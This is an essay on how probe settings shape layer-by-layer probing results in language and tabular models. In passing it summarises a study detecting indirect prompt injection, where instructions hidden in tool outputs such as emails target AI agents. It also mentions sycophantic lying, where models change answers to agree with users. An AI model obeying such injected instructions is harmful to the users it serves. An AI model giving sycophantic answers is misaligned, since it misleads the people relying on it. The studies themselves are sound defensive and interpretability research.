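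The choice of probe also affects what we can conclude about deeper layers. A preprint of Li and Subramani's paper says that lexical information becomes increasingly nonlinear with depth. An MLP advantage that grew in later layers would support this, but the MLP did worse than the linear probe throughout. Its disadvantage shrank with depth, which might reflect more nonlinear information or only the linear probe's lower accuracy, which left less room for a gap. The abstract of the version published in July 2026 more cautiously says that lexical identity "increasingly weakens with depth".

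On English inflection, linear regression and the MLP had accuracies of 0.9 to 1.0 at every depth. Random forests, which combine many decision trees that each split the data using one feature at a time, scored between 0.65 and 0.90, and their accuracy declined across the layers. A researcher who used only random forests might conclude that inflection fades with depth, although linear probes would show it as equally available throughout.

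One possible reason is that deeper layers spread information about inflection over more neurons. A linear probe can add up many weak signals in a single step, but a decision tree needs a series of splits to approximate that sum. Hernandez and Andreas found that when they removed neurons from BERT, part-of-speech accuracy fell sooner in deeper layers, which would fit this explanation. It is still a conjecture, because Li and Subramani did not vary the number of neurons available to the forests.

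On other tasks, linear and nonlinear probes agree closely. *Language Directions in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) compares how well the two identify the input's language in six models. In five of them, the average difference in accuracy was no more than half a percentage point. An average can hide larger differences at individual layers, but accuracy rose by 73.5 to 80.7 points between the embedding layer and the next layer, so a difference of a few points between probes would not change where the main increase occurs.

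*Morphosyntactic probing of multilingual BERT models* (2023) found little difference in accuracy between its usual probe, which had 50 hidden units, and four alternatives. Two were linear, one had 100 hidden units, and one had two hidden layers. But each probe received a learned blend of all the layers. They could have relied on different layers and still reached similar accuracy, so this result doesn't show whether changing the probe would change the layer profile.

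### Accuracy and selectivity on ELMo

Changing the score can reverse the ranking of two layers even when the probe and its training stay the same, as happened with Hewitt and Liang's linear part-of-speech probes on ELMo. Each control accuracy below is the reported accuracy minus the reported selectivity.

| Measure, in per cent or percentage points | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on real tags | 97.2 | 96.6 |
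| Accuracy on random tags | 71.2 | 65.2 |
| Selectivity | 26.0 | 31.4 |

ELMo's layer 1 gives higher probe accuracy, but layer 2 gives higher selectivity, the gap between accuracy on real tags and accuracy on random tags. Moving from layer 1 to layer 2 lowers accuracy by 0.6 points on real tags and by 6.0 points on random tags. Layer 2's whole advantage in selectivity therefore comes from the probe being worse at memorising words there. Accuracy is the better guide for predicting tags from ELMo.

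Hewitt and Liang did not vary stopping or rank in this comparison, but their other results suggest that probe settings could affect it. When they adjusted the linear probe on layer 1 to be more selective, its selectivity rose from 26.0 to 33.0, a gain of 7.0 points, which is more than layer 2's 5.4-point lead in the table. They tried this adjustment only on layer 1, but if it helped layer 2 much less, layer 1 would have the higher selectivity.

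The dependency task does not show the same reversal. With bilinear probes, selectivity was 6.7 at layer 1 and 6.2 at layer 2. The paper reports two different accuracies for the bilinear probe on layer 1, and they differ by more than this half point, so the results don't establish which layer has higher selectivity.

### Activation size and learned layer weights

Learned layer weights can mislead when activations are much larger at some layers than at others. The input to a probe trained on a blend of layers is

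h = γ Σ s(ℓ)h(ℓ)

where h(ℓ) is the activation vector at layer ℓ, s(ℓ) is that layer's weight and γ scales the whole sum. The weights are positive and add up to one. A layer's contribution has length γ s(ℓ)‖h(ℓ)‖, so it depends on both the weight and the length of the activation vector. A layer whose vectors are a tenth as long needs ten times the weight to contribute equally.

In a 12-layer network with an embedding layer numbered 0, suppose the best blend gives all 13 layers equal contributions. If their vectors have the same length, every weight is 1/13 and the centre of gravity is layer 6. If the embedding vectors were a tenth as long but carried the same information, keeping the contributions equal would require a weight of 10/22, or 0.45, for the embedding layer and 1/22 for each other layer. The centre of gravity would drop to 78/22, or about 3.5. A researcher could conclude that the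 network represents the property much earlier, even though only the scale of one layer has changed.

Fayyaz and colleagues identified this problem in XLNet, a language model from 2019. Its embedding layer has small activation norms and can receive a large learned weight without being especially informative. The problem is less serious in BERT, whose norms are similar across layers. The researchers therefore stopped relying on learned weights and probed each layer separately, using minimum description length, which measures how compactly a probe can encode the labels. This avoids dividing weight among layers, although differences in activation size can still affect how quickly each probe learns.

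Learned weights may also depend on when training stops. The gradient for a layer's weight is proportional to the size of that layer's activations, so plain gradient descent is slow to adjust the weight of a layer with small activations. In the example, training would normally start with equal weights and a centre of gravity at layer 6. As the embedding layer gained weight, the centre would move towards 3.5, and stopping early could leave it anywhere in between. Fayyaz and colleagues were concerned with activation size, not training length, so their results don't show how much early stopping matters in XLNet.

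## When does a layer profile survive a change of probe settings?

Some findings about layers survive a change of probe settings, mainly those where the differences between layers are much larger than the effect of the setting. The best example is a jump of about 30 percentage points between two neighbouring layers, which appeared at every penalty strength tried. A stable peak on a nearly flat profile is weaker evidence, and a profile where every layer scores close to the maximum can't be used to test stability.

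### A jump that appeared at every penalty strength

Tabular foundation models are networks that take a table with labels for only some rows and predict the missing labels without further training. Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, trained logistic-regression probes on one such model, TabPFNv2. They probed 13 layers (the input and blocks 0 to 11) and allowed the solver up to 2,000 iterations so that the fits would converge.

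They then refitted the probes at five penalty strengths, on 45 datasets with five random seeds each, for a total of 14,625 fits. The activations stayed the same, so only the penalty varied. The table shows average accuracy for some layers. C is the inverse of the penalty strength, so a small C means a strong penalty.

| Layer | C = 0.01 | C = 0.1 | C = 1 | C = 10 | C = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
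| 3 | 0.490 | 0.448 | 0.448 | 0.447 | 0.447 |
| 4 | 0.539 | 0.531 | 0.527 | 0.518 | 0.500 |
| 8 | 0.483 | 0.481 | 0.480 | 0.477 | 0.460 |
| 9 | 0.804 | 0.778 | 0.771 | 0.773 | 0.772 |
| 10 | 0.802 | 0.795 | 0.790 | 0.788 | 0.784 |
| Jump from 8 to 9 | 0.321 | 0.297 | 0.291 | 0.296 | 0.312 |

The jump from layer 8 to layer 9 was between 0.291 and 0.321 at every strength. Biloš and colleagues conclude that it comes from the representation, not the probe fit.

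Smaller differences were less stable. The peak was at layer 10 for four of the penalties but moved to layer 9 for the strongest, by a margin of 0.002. Layer 8 scored 0.032 higher than layer 3 at C = 1 but 0.007 lower at C = 0.01. If the onset were defined as the first layer above 0.5, it would be layer 4 at most strengths but could move to layer 9 at C = 100, where layer 4 scored only 0.500. Requiring two consecutive layers above 0.5 would put the onset at layer 9 at every strength.

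In the same data, going from C = 1 to C = 0.01 changed accuracy by between −0.002 (layer 11) and +0.049 (the input), so the difference between any two layers changed by at most 0.051. A gap larger than that could not reverse, and the jump is almost six times that size.

A jump that doesn't depend on the penalty could still depend on another part of the method. Always guessing the commonest class would be right about half the time on average, yet the probes did worse than this at nearly every layer before layer 9. One possible reason is that, according to the main text, the researchers trained the probes on labelled rows and tested them on unlabelled ones. A probe could then learn to read the label that the model had been given, which is missing from the test rows. In that case, the jump would show where the two kinds of row become similar enough for one probe to work on both, and class information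 might already be present earlier. (An appendix describes testing on held-out labelled rows instead.)

An experiment without probes also suggests that layer 9 is important. When Biloš and colleagues made the model attend equally to all labelled rows at that layer, the accuracy of the model's own predictions fell from 0.87 to 0.49.

### What a penalty sweep can show about stopping and rank

A penalty sweep helps show the effect of early stopping because the penalty and early stopping both mainly keep the weights on low-variance directions small. In the usual software, C multiplies the total loss over n training examples, so a given C is roughly equivalent to stopping gradient descent when the learning rate times the number of steps equals C × n. With 500 examples and a learning rate of 0.1, the five penalties would correspond to stopping after about 50, 500, 5,000, 50,000 and 500,000 steps.

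But this sweep doesn't show what happens when a probe stops much too soon. At the strongest penalty, 12 of the 13 layers had higher accuracy than at C = 1, so even that penalty was too weak to do clear harm. The correspondence between penalty strength and early stopping is only approximate for logistic regression, and it doesn't cover optimisers such as Adam.

The sweep shows even less about rank, because a penalty shrinks directions without removing any. Limiting learned rank would make no difference on two-class datasets, about half of those in the main study, but reducing dimensions with PCA could. Biloš and colleagues measured each layer's effective rank, which equals the number of directions when variance is spread evenly and is lower when a few directions dominate. It was 42 at layer 1, 10 at layer 2, 16 at layer 8 and 23 at layer 9, so keeping a fixed number of principal components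 could again affect some layers more than others.

### Peak layers at different training lengths

The most direct evidence on early stopping comes from Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*. They studied attacks that hide malicious instructions in the output of tools an AI agent uses, such as an email reader. They trained a linear probe to predict, from the model's hidden state just before it began its reply, whether the latest tool result contained such an attack.

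The experiment trained probes on eight models: Qwen3-8B, three sizes of Qwen3.5 (2B, 9B and 27B), GPT-oss-20B, Gemma-4-31B, GLM-5.2 and Kimi-K3. It compared their layer profiles after 1, 3, 5 and 10 epochs. An epoch was roughly 400 to 600 steps, so the longest runs took about 4,000 to 6,000 steps.

Dong and colleagues describe the strongest layers as generally stable across these budgets for models with complete sweeps, but they also report that the peak shifted for some models and that the best number of epochs varied. Kimi-K3's peak stayed at layer 92 of 93 throughout, although its AUROC (where 0.5 is guessing) fell from 0.974 after one epoch to 0.953 after ten. The paper gives two values for the default five epochs, 0.977 and 0.960, which differ by almost as much.

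Two features of the study may have made the peaks look more stable than they would be elsewhere. The researchers standardised the inputs at each layer, which reduces differences in learning speed. They also chose the best layer using the same held-out set they used to report its score. That set contained tasks, attacks and agent instructions that were new to the probes, but using it to choose the layer makes the top score slightly optimistic. The four budgets are also not independent checks, because chance features of the shared test examples can raise the same layer's score each time. Dong and colleagues present the peaks as descriptive and recommend using a separate set to choose a layer in practice.

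Changing the type of probe affected some layers much more than others. On layers 4, 12, 18 and 24 of Qwen3-8B, linear probes had AUROCs of 0.948 to 0.972, while residual MLPs, which are nonlinear probes with a shortcut connection, had AUROCs of 0.810 to 0.955. The residual MLP must therefore have scored at least 0.138 below the linear probe at its worst layer and at most 0.017 below it at its best, so switching probes changed the difference between those two layers by at least 0.121. Dong and colleagues say that the observed predictability is not tied to a particular probing configuration. That is a fair claim about whether a signal is present, but it doesn't follow that the layer profile is equally independent of the probe.

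The learning rate and batch size tests covered only layers 12, 18 and 24. With ten epochs and otherwise default settings, AUROC at these layers ranged from 0.966 to 0.972. Raising the learning rate from 0.0001 to 0.003 lowered the range to 0.912 to 0.926. The loss of about 0.05 was similar at all three layers, but still large enough to reverse the small gaps between them.

### Why the peak means little on a plateau

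In Qwen3-8B, layers far apart can have almost the same score. A probe trained on English data had an AUROC of 0.975 at layer 25 and peaked at 0.976 at layer 34. That difference of 0.001 is too small to single out layer 34 as the place where the model represents an attack.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, found a similar plateau in LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B-it. They chose a layer at about 44 per cent of each model's depth in advance, then checked that choice at ten depths. Averaged over three concepts, the chosen layer's AUROC was within 0.004 of the best layer's in every model, though the average could hide a larger gap for one concept.

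Their probes have no stopping rule. Each direction is proportional to

(Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ

where Δμ is the difference between the two classes' average activations, Σ is the covariance within the classes, I is the identity matrix and λ controls how much Σ matters. The calculation gives the answer at once, so incomplete training can't explain the plateau.

On a plateau like this, noise can determine which layer scores highest. Suppose ten layers have the same true AUROC, and each measurement has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.005. Every layer is equally likely to be the peak, and the highest score will be about 0.008 too high on average. If a new probe setting produced new independent errors of the same size, the peak would stay at the same layer only one time in ten. In practice, the errors are correlated because the layers share test examples, so the peak may move less often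 without being any more meaningful.

A study's conclusion can be reliable even if the peak in its layer profile is not. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, Sadeghi and Becker found that steering favoured directions closer to Δμ than probing did. This finding therefore hardly depends on which layer they chose.

### Stable profiles and saturated ones

A profile can also look stable because the task is too easy. If two layers both score 100 per cent under every setting, we can't tell which represents the property better.

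*When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (Hai and Li, 2026) shows how this happens with probes for social bias. Studies of these probes often use pairs like "He is a doctor" and "She is a doctor", in which every text contains a demographic marker. Hai and Li's probes had AUROCs of about 1.0 on these texts, but AUROCs this high give almost no information about how far apart the two classes are.

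They model each class as a normal distribution with the same covariance, and write s for the distance between the class centres, measured relative to the spread within a class. Only a fraction α of texts carry a marker. The others sit halfway between the centres and contain no information about their label. The highest possible AUROC is then

α²Φ(s/√2) + 2α(1 − α)Φ(s/(2√2)) + (1 − α)²/2

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The three terms cover pairs in which both texts, one text or neither text has a marker. Suppose four layers differ only in s:

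| Separation s | AUROC, every text marked | AUROC, 30% of texts marked |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.921 | 0.647 |
| 4 | 0.998 | 0.722 |
| 8 | 1.000 | 0.754 |
| 40 | 1.000 | 0.755 |

When every text is marked, separations of 4 and 8 give nearly the same score. When 30 per cent are marked, their scores differ by 0.032, but separations of 8 and 40 still look the same because no probe can score above 0.755 on such data. A score well below 1 can therefore be saturated. This range matters because Hai and Li estimated separations of about 8 to 40 for demographic markers in real models.

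Reblitz-Richardson found saturation while following OLMo-2 1B through early pre-training. The average accuracy of the probes for morally loaded words reached about 95 per cent by step 4,000 and then barely changed up to step 36,000. Reblitz-Richardson designed the noise test mentioned earlier to show what accuracy was missing. The measure, called fragility, records the smallest amount of noise in the test activations that makes the trained probe fail:

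σ*(ℓ) = the smallest σ in {0.1, 0.3, 1, 3, 10} at which accuracy at layer ℓ falls below 0.6

A low critical noise (σ*) means that a small amount of noise is enough to make the probe fail. This measure can distinguish models with similar probe accuracy. Peak accuracy was 0.74 or 0.75 after further training on each of three kinds of text, but average critical noise was 5.63 after training on blunt moral statements such as "Stealing is wrong" and 6.94 and 7.38 after training on the two sets of more natural text.

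Comparing layers still requires rescaling each one first, because activation size differs with depth. Fragility can also saturate. Many late layers reached the maximum of 10, so Reblitz-Richardson extended the range to 100 where this was common.

It also depends on how the researcher trained the probe. If an example's score is m on the correct side of the boundary and the probe's weights have length ‖w‖, noise leaves the prediction correct with probability

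Φ(m / (σ‖w‖))

Increasing all the weights by the same factor scales m and ‖w‖ equally, so fragility doesn't change. Longer training can still change fragility after accuracy has levelled off, because it can change the direction of the weights. Reblitz-Richardson didn't vary the length of probe training, so the study doesn't show how much fragility would change with a different stopping rule.

### Which conditions make a profile stable?

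A large gap between layers is the best-supported condition for a profile to survive. In the tabular study, the jump of about 0.29 survived every penalty, while some gaps of around 0.03 or less reversed. The study tested this directly, but for only one probe setting on one model. The size of gap needed depends on which setting changes. Changing the penalty altered differences between layers by up to about 0.05, while switching to a residual MLP altered one by at least 0.12.

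Ample training data should also help, but this is mostly an inference. Dong and colleagues found that a Qwen3-8B probe had an AUROC of 0.909 when trained on only 256 examples and 0.976 when trained on the full set of about 32,000. That gap is much larger than many differences between layers. They didn't repeat the comparison at every layer, so the loss could be roughly equal across layers.

The amount of test data matters too. Hai and Li derive the smallest fraction of marked texts at which a test can reliably detect any signal. For a 5 per cent false-positive rate and an 80 per cent chance of detection, it is approximately

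α* = 5.1 / (s√n)

With a separation of 2, about a quarter of the texts would need a marker when n = 100 test texts, and 2.5 per cent when n = 10,000. A flat profile near chance may therefore mean only that the study was too small, and one near the ceiling may mean that the task was too easy.

No study here compared converged and unconverged probes at every layer to test whether convergence makes profiles more stable. Biloš and colleagues aimed for convergence throughout, and Sadeghi and Becker calculated their probes directly. Dong and colleagues found mostly stable peaks with fixed training lengths, so full convergence may not always be necessary, at least when the inputs are standardised.

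Keeping scores below the ceiling is different because it makes instability visible, as the calculations for bias probes show, but doesn't make a profile stable. None of these studies varied rank at every layer, so even the jump in TabPFNv2 hasn't been tested against a rank limit.

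## Should every layer get the same probe settings?

Every layer should get the same value for a setting that is part of what the study is meant to measure. For example, a study of how well a linear probe can read a property through ten directions should use exactly ten at every layer. Other settings, such as the learning rate and the penalty, only help the probe fit, and their best values can differ between layers. For those, running the same search at every layer is usually fairer than using the same value.

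### Simple probes and best-performing probes

Hewitt and Liang argued for restricted probes. Because a probe with enough capacity and training data can learn the task on its own, they treated high accuracy as weak evidence about the network and preferred selective probes, even if they were slightly less accurate.

Tiago Pimentel and colleagues took the opposite position in 2020. They define probing as estimating the mutual information between a property T and the activations R. The divergence in the identity from information theory cannot be negative, so

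I(T;R) ≥ H(T) − H(p,q)

Every probe gives a lower bound on the information in the activations, and the probe with the lowest loss gives the tightest bound. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should use the best-performing probe they can find, however complex it is. They see no problem with a probe that has learned the task well, because it can only predict new examples from information the activations contain.

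This position has an awkward consequence for layer profiles. As noted earlier, deeper layers cannot add information about the input, so for the activations of a whole sentence

I(T;R(ℓ+1)) ≤ I(T;R(ℓ)) ≤ I(T;sentence)

Pimentel and colleagues also argue that little or no information is lost. If different sentences always produce different activations, all three quantities are equal, and a perfect probe that could read the whole sentence would have the same loss at every layer. So if a real whole-sentence probe improves with depth, it must be because its loss has moved closer to the perfect probe's. This does not apply to word-by-word probes.

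Like Hewitt and Liang, Zhu and Rudzicz recommend choosing probes with a control rather than by loss alone, because a low loss has two possible causes. On a single layer, however, H(T) and I(T;R) are fixed, so a lower expected loss always means a smaller divergence. The ambiguity matters when comparing layers, because the lower bound on I(T;R) can be looser at one layer than at another. Researchers can use Pimentel's rule to choose a probe at each layer, but it doesn't make the comparison between layers fair.

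### Information that a given probe can use

Yilun Xu and colleagues proposed a definition in 2020 that makes the probe part of the quantity. They start with a family V of allowed predictors, such as all linear probes, and take the best loss that any member can reach:

H_V(T|R) = min over f in V of −E[log f(T|R)]

The usable information is the improvement over the best predictor in V that ignores the activations:

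I_V(R→T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T|R)

If V contains every possible predictor, usable information is ordinary mutual information. With a smaller family, usable information can increase with depth. Suppose one layer contains two independent random bits, x₁ and x₂, and the property is whether they differ. A linear probe on x₁ and x₂ can do no better than guessing, so the usable information is zero. If the next layer also computes the product x₁x₂, the property equals x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂, and a linear probe can predict it perfectly. The second layer adds one bit of linearly usable information, although both layers have one bit of mutual information with the property.

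This definition also separates the two parts of a probe's divergence:

KL(p‖q) = [H_V(T|R) − H(T|R)] + [H(p,q) − H_V(T|R)]

The first bracket is how much even the best probe in the family misses, and the second is how far the trained probe falls short of that best probe. If the study is about that family, only the second is an error.

A rank limit can be part of what a claim defines or a confound, depending on the claim. If the claim is that a rank-2 linear probe can predict a property better from layer A than from layer B, V is the family of linear probes with rank up to 2, and tuning the rank at each layer would change the question. If the claim is that layer A contains more information about the property, the same limit is a confound. In the four-part example earlier, probes predicted the property better from layer A than from layer B at rank 2 but worse at rank 4, and neither result measures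 the total information in the layers.

PCA reduction is harder to defend as a definition. "Linear access through the ten directions of greatest variance" is precise, but rescaling a single feature can change which directions those are.

### Can early stopping be part of the definition?

Learned rank is suitable for defining usable information because a reversible linear change to the activations doesn't affect it. If another layer's activations are h′ = Mh, where M is invertible, then the weights AM⁻¹ on h′ have the same rank as A on h and give the same predictions. The usable information for rank-k linear probes is therefore the same at both layers, whatever optimiser the researcher uses.

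Early stopping lacks this property. The probe that gradient descent reaches in 100 steps depends on the optimiser, the learning rate, the starting weights and, as the earlier examples showed, the scale of the features. A stopping rule also doesn't define a family of probes to choose the best from, because a training run with fixed data and a fixed seed produces only one probe.

A researcher could replace the stopping rule with a limit on the length of the weights, ‖w‖ ≤ B, and train to convergence. This limit defines a family of probes, and early stopping roughly imitates it, since the weights start near zero and grow. The limit's effect still depends on feature scale, so the researcher would also have to specify the scaling, for example by standardising the features at each layer.

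A study might instead measure how fast a probe learns. This is legitimate if the claim specifies the optimiser and the feature scaling. It requires a curve of performance against training steps at each layer, because a single score at step 100 can't show whether the probe is learning slowly or the layer contains little information it can use.

The most common reason for stopping early is to avoid overfitting, so that the probe gets closer to the best predictor in its family. The best stopping point for this can differ between layers. In the earlier example with noisy targets, it came much later for one layer than for the other. Preventing overfitting therefore justifies choosing the stopping point separately for each layer, not using one fixed training length for all of them.

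### The same penalty can be a different restriction

Identical settings are attractive because they are cheap and easy to reproduce, and no layer gets more attempts than another. But the same number can restrict layers by very different amounts. For ridge regression, the effective number of parameters is

df(α) = Σ λ / (λ + α)

where λ is the variance along each direction and α is the penalty. A direction that the probe can use freely adds almost 1 to the total, and one that the penalty suppresses adds almost 0. With α = 0.1 and 100 directions per layer:

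| Variances at the layer | Effective number of parameters |
|---|---|
| 100 directions of variance 1 | 91 |
| 100 directions of variance 0.01 | 9 |
| One of variance 90.1 and 99 of variance 0.1 | 50 |

Standardising each feature to variance 1 would remove the difference between the first two layers. It wouldn't help with the third, which corresponds to 100 standardised features with a correlation of 0.9 between every pair. The third layer has the same total variance as the first, but the penalty leaves its probe with little more than half as many effective parameters.

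A researcher could choose α at each layer so that every probe has the same effective number of parameters. The probes would then be equally restricted, but a layer that holds the property in narrow directions would still lose more of its signal. If the penalty isn't part of the claim, it makes more sense to choose the α that gives the best predictions on new data at each layer.

### One search for every layer

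Tuning each layer separately adds selection optimism, just as picking the best layer does. With the same noise as in the earlier plateau example, the best of 30 equally good settings will appear about 0.010 better than it is, on average. If one layer gets 30 attempts and its neighbour gets one, the first can appear to lead by 0.010 even when the two layers are equally good. Tuning also takes time, since 30 settings at 32 layers with five random seeds means training 4,800 probes.

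A reasonable compromise is to tune the probes at every layer with the same search ranges, number of trials and validation data, then score the chosen probes on separate test data. The layers can still end up with different learning rates or penalties. Picking the best of several trials inflates the validation score. Using the same number of trials makes this inflation roughly equal across layers, and the separate test data keep it out of the reported scores. If the best value at any layer is at the edge of its range, the researcher should widen that range for every layer.

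Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, came close to this. They trained probes to predict grammatical trees from BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, then tested them on sentences with many of the real words replaced by invented ones. They searched at every fourth layer of each 24-layer model, which gives seven layers counting the embeddings. The search used ten random trials, apparently at each layer, and drew three settings:

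- Learning rate: 0.00005 to 0.005.
- Rank: 1 up to the full width of the activations, which was 1,024.
- Dropout: 0.1 to 0.8.

Hall Maudslay and Cotterell chose the best layer by its loss on 1,400 development sentences and reported results on 1,398 others, so the choice of layer could not inflate the final scores. All three models did worse on the invented words, by an average of 15.4 percentage points for one type of probe. The researchers wanted to know whether the probes relied on meaning, and ten trials may well have been enough for that.

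Ten random trials per layer would be too few to compare layers reliably. If a fifth of the search space gives a well-fitted probe, ten independent trials have an 89 per cent chance of including at least one such setting. The chance that this happens at all seven layers is only 45 per cent, so more often than not at least one layer would look worse through bad luck. Using the same ten random settings at every layer would remove much of this difference in luck.

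When each layer's rank is chosen by search, one layer's best probe might have rank 50 and another's rank 900. Comparing their scores is a sensible way to judge how well a linear map of any rank recovers the tree, but it can't show which layer is better at rank 50.

Every layer had the same stopping rule. Training ran for at most 20 epochs and ended sooner if the loss failed to fall for 15 consecutive steps. With 9,444 training sentences in batches of 64, an epoch is about 148 updates. If a step means an update, 15 steps are about a tenth of an epoch, and noise could end a run almost at once if its loss was falling slowly. The search over learning rates would partly compensate, because a faster run at the same layer could be selected instead.

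### Choosing layers before tuning the penalty

Tuning every layer fully can take a lot of compute, so some studies narrow down the layers first. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* with probes that distinguish true from false statements in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They began with logistic regression at a fixed penalty of 1 and scored every fifth layer. They then used the best five layers to compare types of probe, ways of combining tokens, and inputs with and without scaling. They tuned the penalty last, over six values from 0.000001 to 10,000, and settled on layer 33 with a penalty of 0.0001.

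The shortlist therefore came from a penalty 10,000 times as strong as the final one. If the penalty worked exactly like α in the ridge formula, a direction with variance 0.01 would keep 1 per cent of its full weight at a penalty of 1 and 99 per cent at 0.0001. A layer that represents truth mainly in low-variance directions could miss the shortlist and never be tested with the weaker penalty that suits it. This concern applies here because Ying and colleagues found that true and false statements overlap along layer 33's highest-variance directions, so the distinction lies in lower-variance ones.

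The penalty also affected one of their conclusions about post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into a chat assistant. In the Llama models, sycophantic lying, where a model changes its answer to agree with the user, was less aligned with other kinds of falsehood after post-training. In two Qwen2.5 models, the same reduction appeared at a penalty of 1 but not at 0.0001. We can't tell from this whether the penalty would also change the ranking of layers, but it clearly matters too much to leave until the end.

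In every model family they tested, the best layer was the same before and after post-training, which is some evidence that their layer choices were not due to noise alone. A direct check would be to score every sampled layer at all six penalties. An 80-layer model sampled at every fifth layer has 16 candidates, so this would take 96 combinations for each training set. The activations would already be on disk, and logistic regression takes little compute compared with running a 70-billion-parameter model.

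### Scoring the best layer on held-out data

In *Character Information in Language Models*, Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) measured how much choosing the best layer inflates its score. They used eleven tasks to probe 16 language models for facts about spelling, such as the last letter of a word. Every layer got the same probe, a logistic regression on standardised features with a penalty of 0.001 and at most 200 solver iterations. They probed 12 evenly spaced layers in each model. In preliminary runs they had probed every fourth layer, which gave deeper models more layers to choose from and so more chances of a high score by luck.

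They split the words into three groups and tested on each in turn, training on the other two. To score group 1, they used the layer with the best average accuracy on groups 2 and 3. They did the same for the other groups and averaged the results. The selection optimism is the difference between the ordinary peak score and this held-out score. It ranged from 0.001 to 0.019 across tasks and did not consistently increase with model depth. They had decided in advance to restate their preliminary results if the selection optimism exceeded 0.03 and rose with depth.

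Acharya and colleagues acknowledge a small leak in their method. The probe they tested on group 2 had trained on groups 1 and 3, so group 1 still influenced the choice of the layer used to score group 1. A fully nested design would choose that layer using only probes trained and tested within groups 2 and 3. They did not run this design, so the true optimism could be somewhat higher than they report.

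An optimism of up to 0.019 is small compared with the main effects. When the prompt contained no examples, asking a model for a word's last letter raised probe accuracy by about 0.24 on average compared with a neutral sentence. But 0.019 is larger than the gap between neighbouring layers in many profiles. It also covers only the choice of layer, because every probe used the same penalty. Tuning the penalty at each layer could add more optimism.

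Held-out selection gives a fair score for the best layer but doesn't identify that layer, since each group of words can lead to a different choice. For claims about depth, Acharya and colleagues used broad bands of layers, so their conclusion doesn't depend on the exact position of any peak. They found that on four tasks, the effect of asking the question grew with model size in the second half of the network but not in the first quarter.

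### Minimum description length

Some methods don't require choosing certain settings. Minimum description length probing, which Elena Voita and Ivan Titov introduced in 2020, measures how many bits it takes to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. The labels take fewer bits when a probe can use a layer's activations to learn the task well and from few examples.

In their online version, the sender divides the N labelled examples into blocks ending at t₁, t₂, …, t_S = N. With K classes, the first block costs log₂K bits per label, the price of guessing. Both sides then train the same probe on the examples sent so far and use its probabilities to encode the next block. The total is

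L = t₁ log₂K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(labels tᵢ+1 to tᵢ₊₁)

where the sum runs from i = 1 to S − 1 and pᵢ is the probe trained on the first tᵢ examples. Fayyaz and colleagues report compression, which is N log₂K divided by L, so that higher is better and 1 means no better than guessing.

Here is an invented example with 1,000 labels and four classes. The middle columns give the cost in bits per label:

| Labels sent | Layer A | Layer B |
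|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 101–200 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| 201–400 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 401–1,000 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Total bits | 660 | 840 |
| Compression | 3.0 | 2.4 |

Both layers end with equally good probes, so testing only at the end would show no difference. Layer A has the shorter description length because its probe needed fewer examples to reach that performance.

This method removes the need to choose one training-set size, and a probe that overfits small samples uses more bits in the early blocks. The researcher still has to choose the type of probe, its rank, the optimiser and the stopping rule, and now also the block boundaries and the order of the examples. Stopping may matter more than usual, because the researcher has to train a probe for every block. If each one runs for a fixed number of epochs, the probes on the smallest blocks get the fewest updates, and a layer with directions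 that the probe learns slowly takes extra bits even if it needs no more examples.

Fayyaz and colleagues used the online version after projecting each layer's activations to 256 dimensions. For dependency labels, BERT's compression rose from 6.0 at the embedding layer to 15.3 at layer 8, then fell to 11.1 at the last layer. XLNet's rose from 5.0 to 14.1 at layer 6, then fell to 7.3. They concluded that XLNet concentrates linguistic knowledge in earlier layers than BERT. The peaks for dependency labels are two layers apart, but the centres of gravity calculated from the same scores are only 0.4 layers apart, at 6.1 and 6.5. Fayyaz and colleagues didn't vary the 256-dimension limit, so its effect on these profiles is unknown.

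### Accuracy against complexity

In a second 2020 paper, Pimentel and colleagues addressed the question of effort by proposing that researchers report a curve of probe accuracy against complexity. A researcher trains probes of many complexities and keeps those that no simpler probe matches in accuracy. These probes form a frontier, and the area under it summarises the layer or model. Their measures of complexity included the nuclear norm, which is the sum of the weight matrix's singular values and a smooth substitute for rank, and how well the probe could fit shuffled labels.

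Their measure could rank fastText, whose word vectors ignore context, above BERT on simple tasks such as part-of-speech tagging. They took this as a sign that the tasks were too easy and recommended full dependency parsing, where models that use context did much better.

For a layer study, the curve removes the need to pick one rank and shows where one layer overtakes another. Reducing the curve to a single area means the researcher must choose a maximum rank, and that choice can change which layer scores higher. In the four-part example, R² averaged over ranks 1 to 4 is 0.41 for layer A and 0.38 for layer B. Neither layer improves after rank 4, but averaging over ranks 1 to 8 gives 0.46 for A and 0.49 for B.

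Every point on the curve also needs a properly trained probe, so the method doesn't remove problems with stopping. Unlike rank, the nuclear norm depends on feature scale, so the same prediction counts as more complex at a layer where the useful features are smaller.

### Probes with no training loop

A closed-form probe is computed from a formula, so it has no learning rate or stopping point. The simplest one for a yes-or-no property is the difference of means, which also has no penalty or rank to set. Its direction runs from the average activation of one class to the average of the other, and an example's score is its position along that direction.

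The formula still treats layers differently if their features have different scales. For two normally distributed classes with average difference Δμ and a shared covariance Σ, the probe's AUROC is Φ(d/√2), where

d = ‖Δμ‖² / √(ΔμᵀΣΔμ)

Suppose two independent features each have variance 1 and a difference of 1 between the class averages. A difference-of-means probe then has a d of 1.41 and an AUROC of 0.84. If another layer makes the first feature ten times larger, d drops to 1.01 and the AUROC to 0.76, because the enlarged feature dominates the score. The best linear probe would reach an AUROC of 0.84 at both layers. Extreme early stopping has the same scale problem, because gradient descent starts in the difference-of-means direction. Standardising the features would fix this example but not differences caused by correlated features.

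Formulas that correct for correlations, such as the one Sadeghi and Becker used, need no optimiser, but they still need a penalty, set by λ, to keep the covariance estimate stable.

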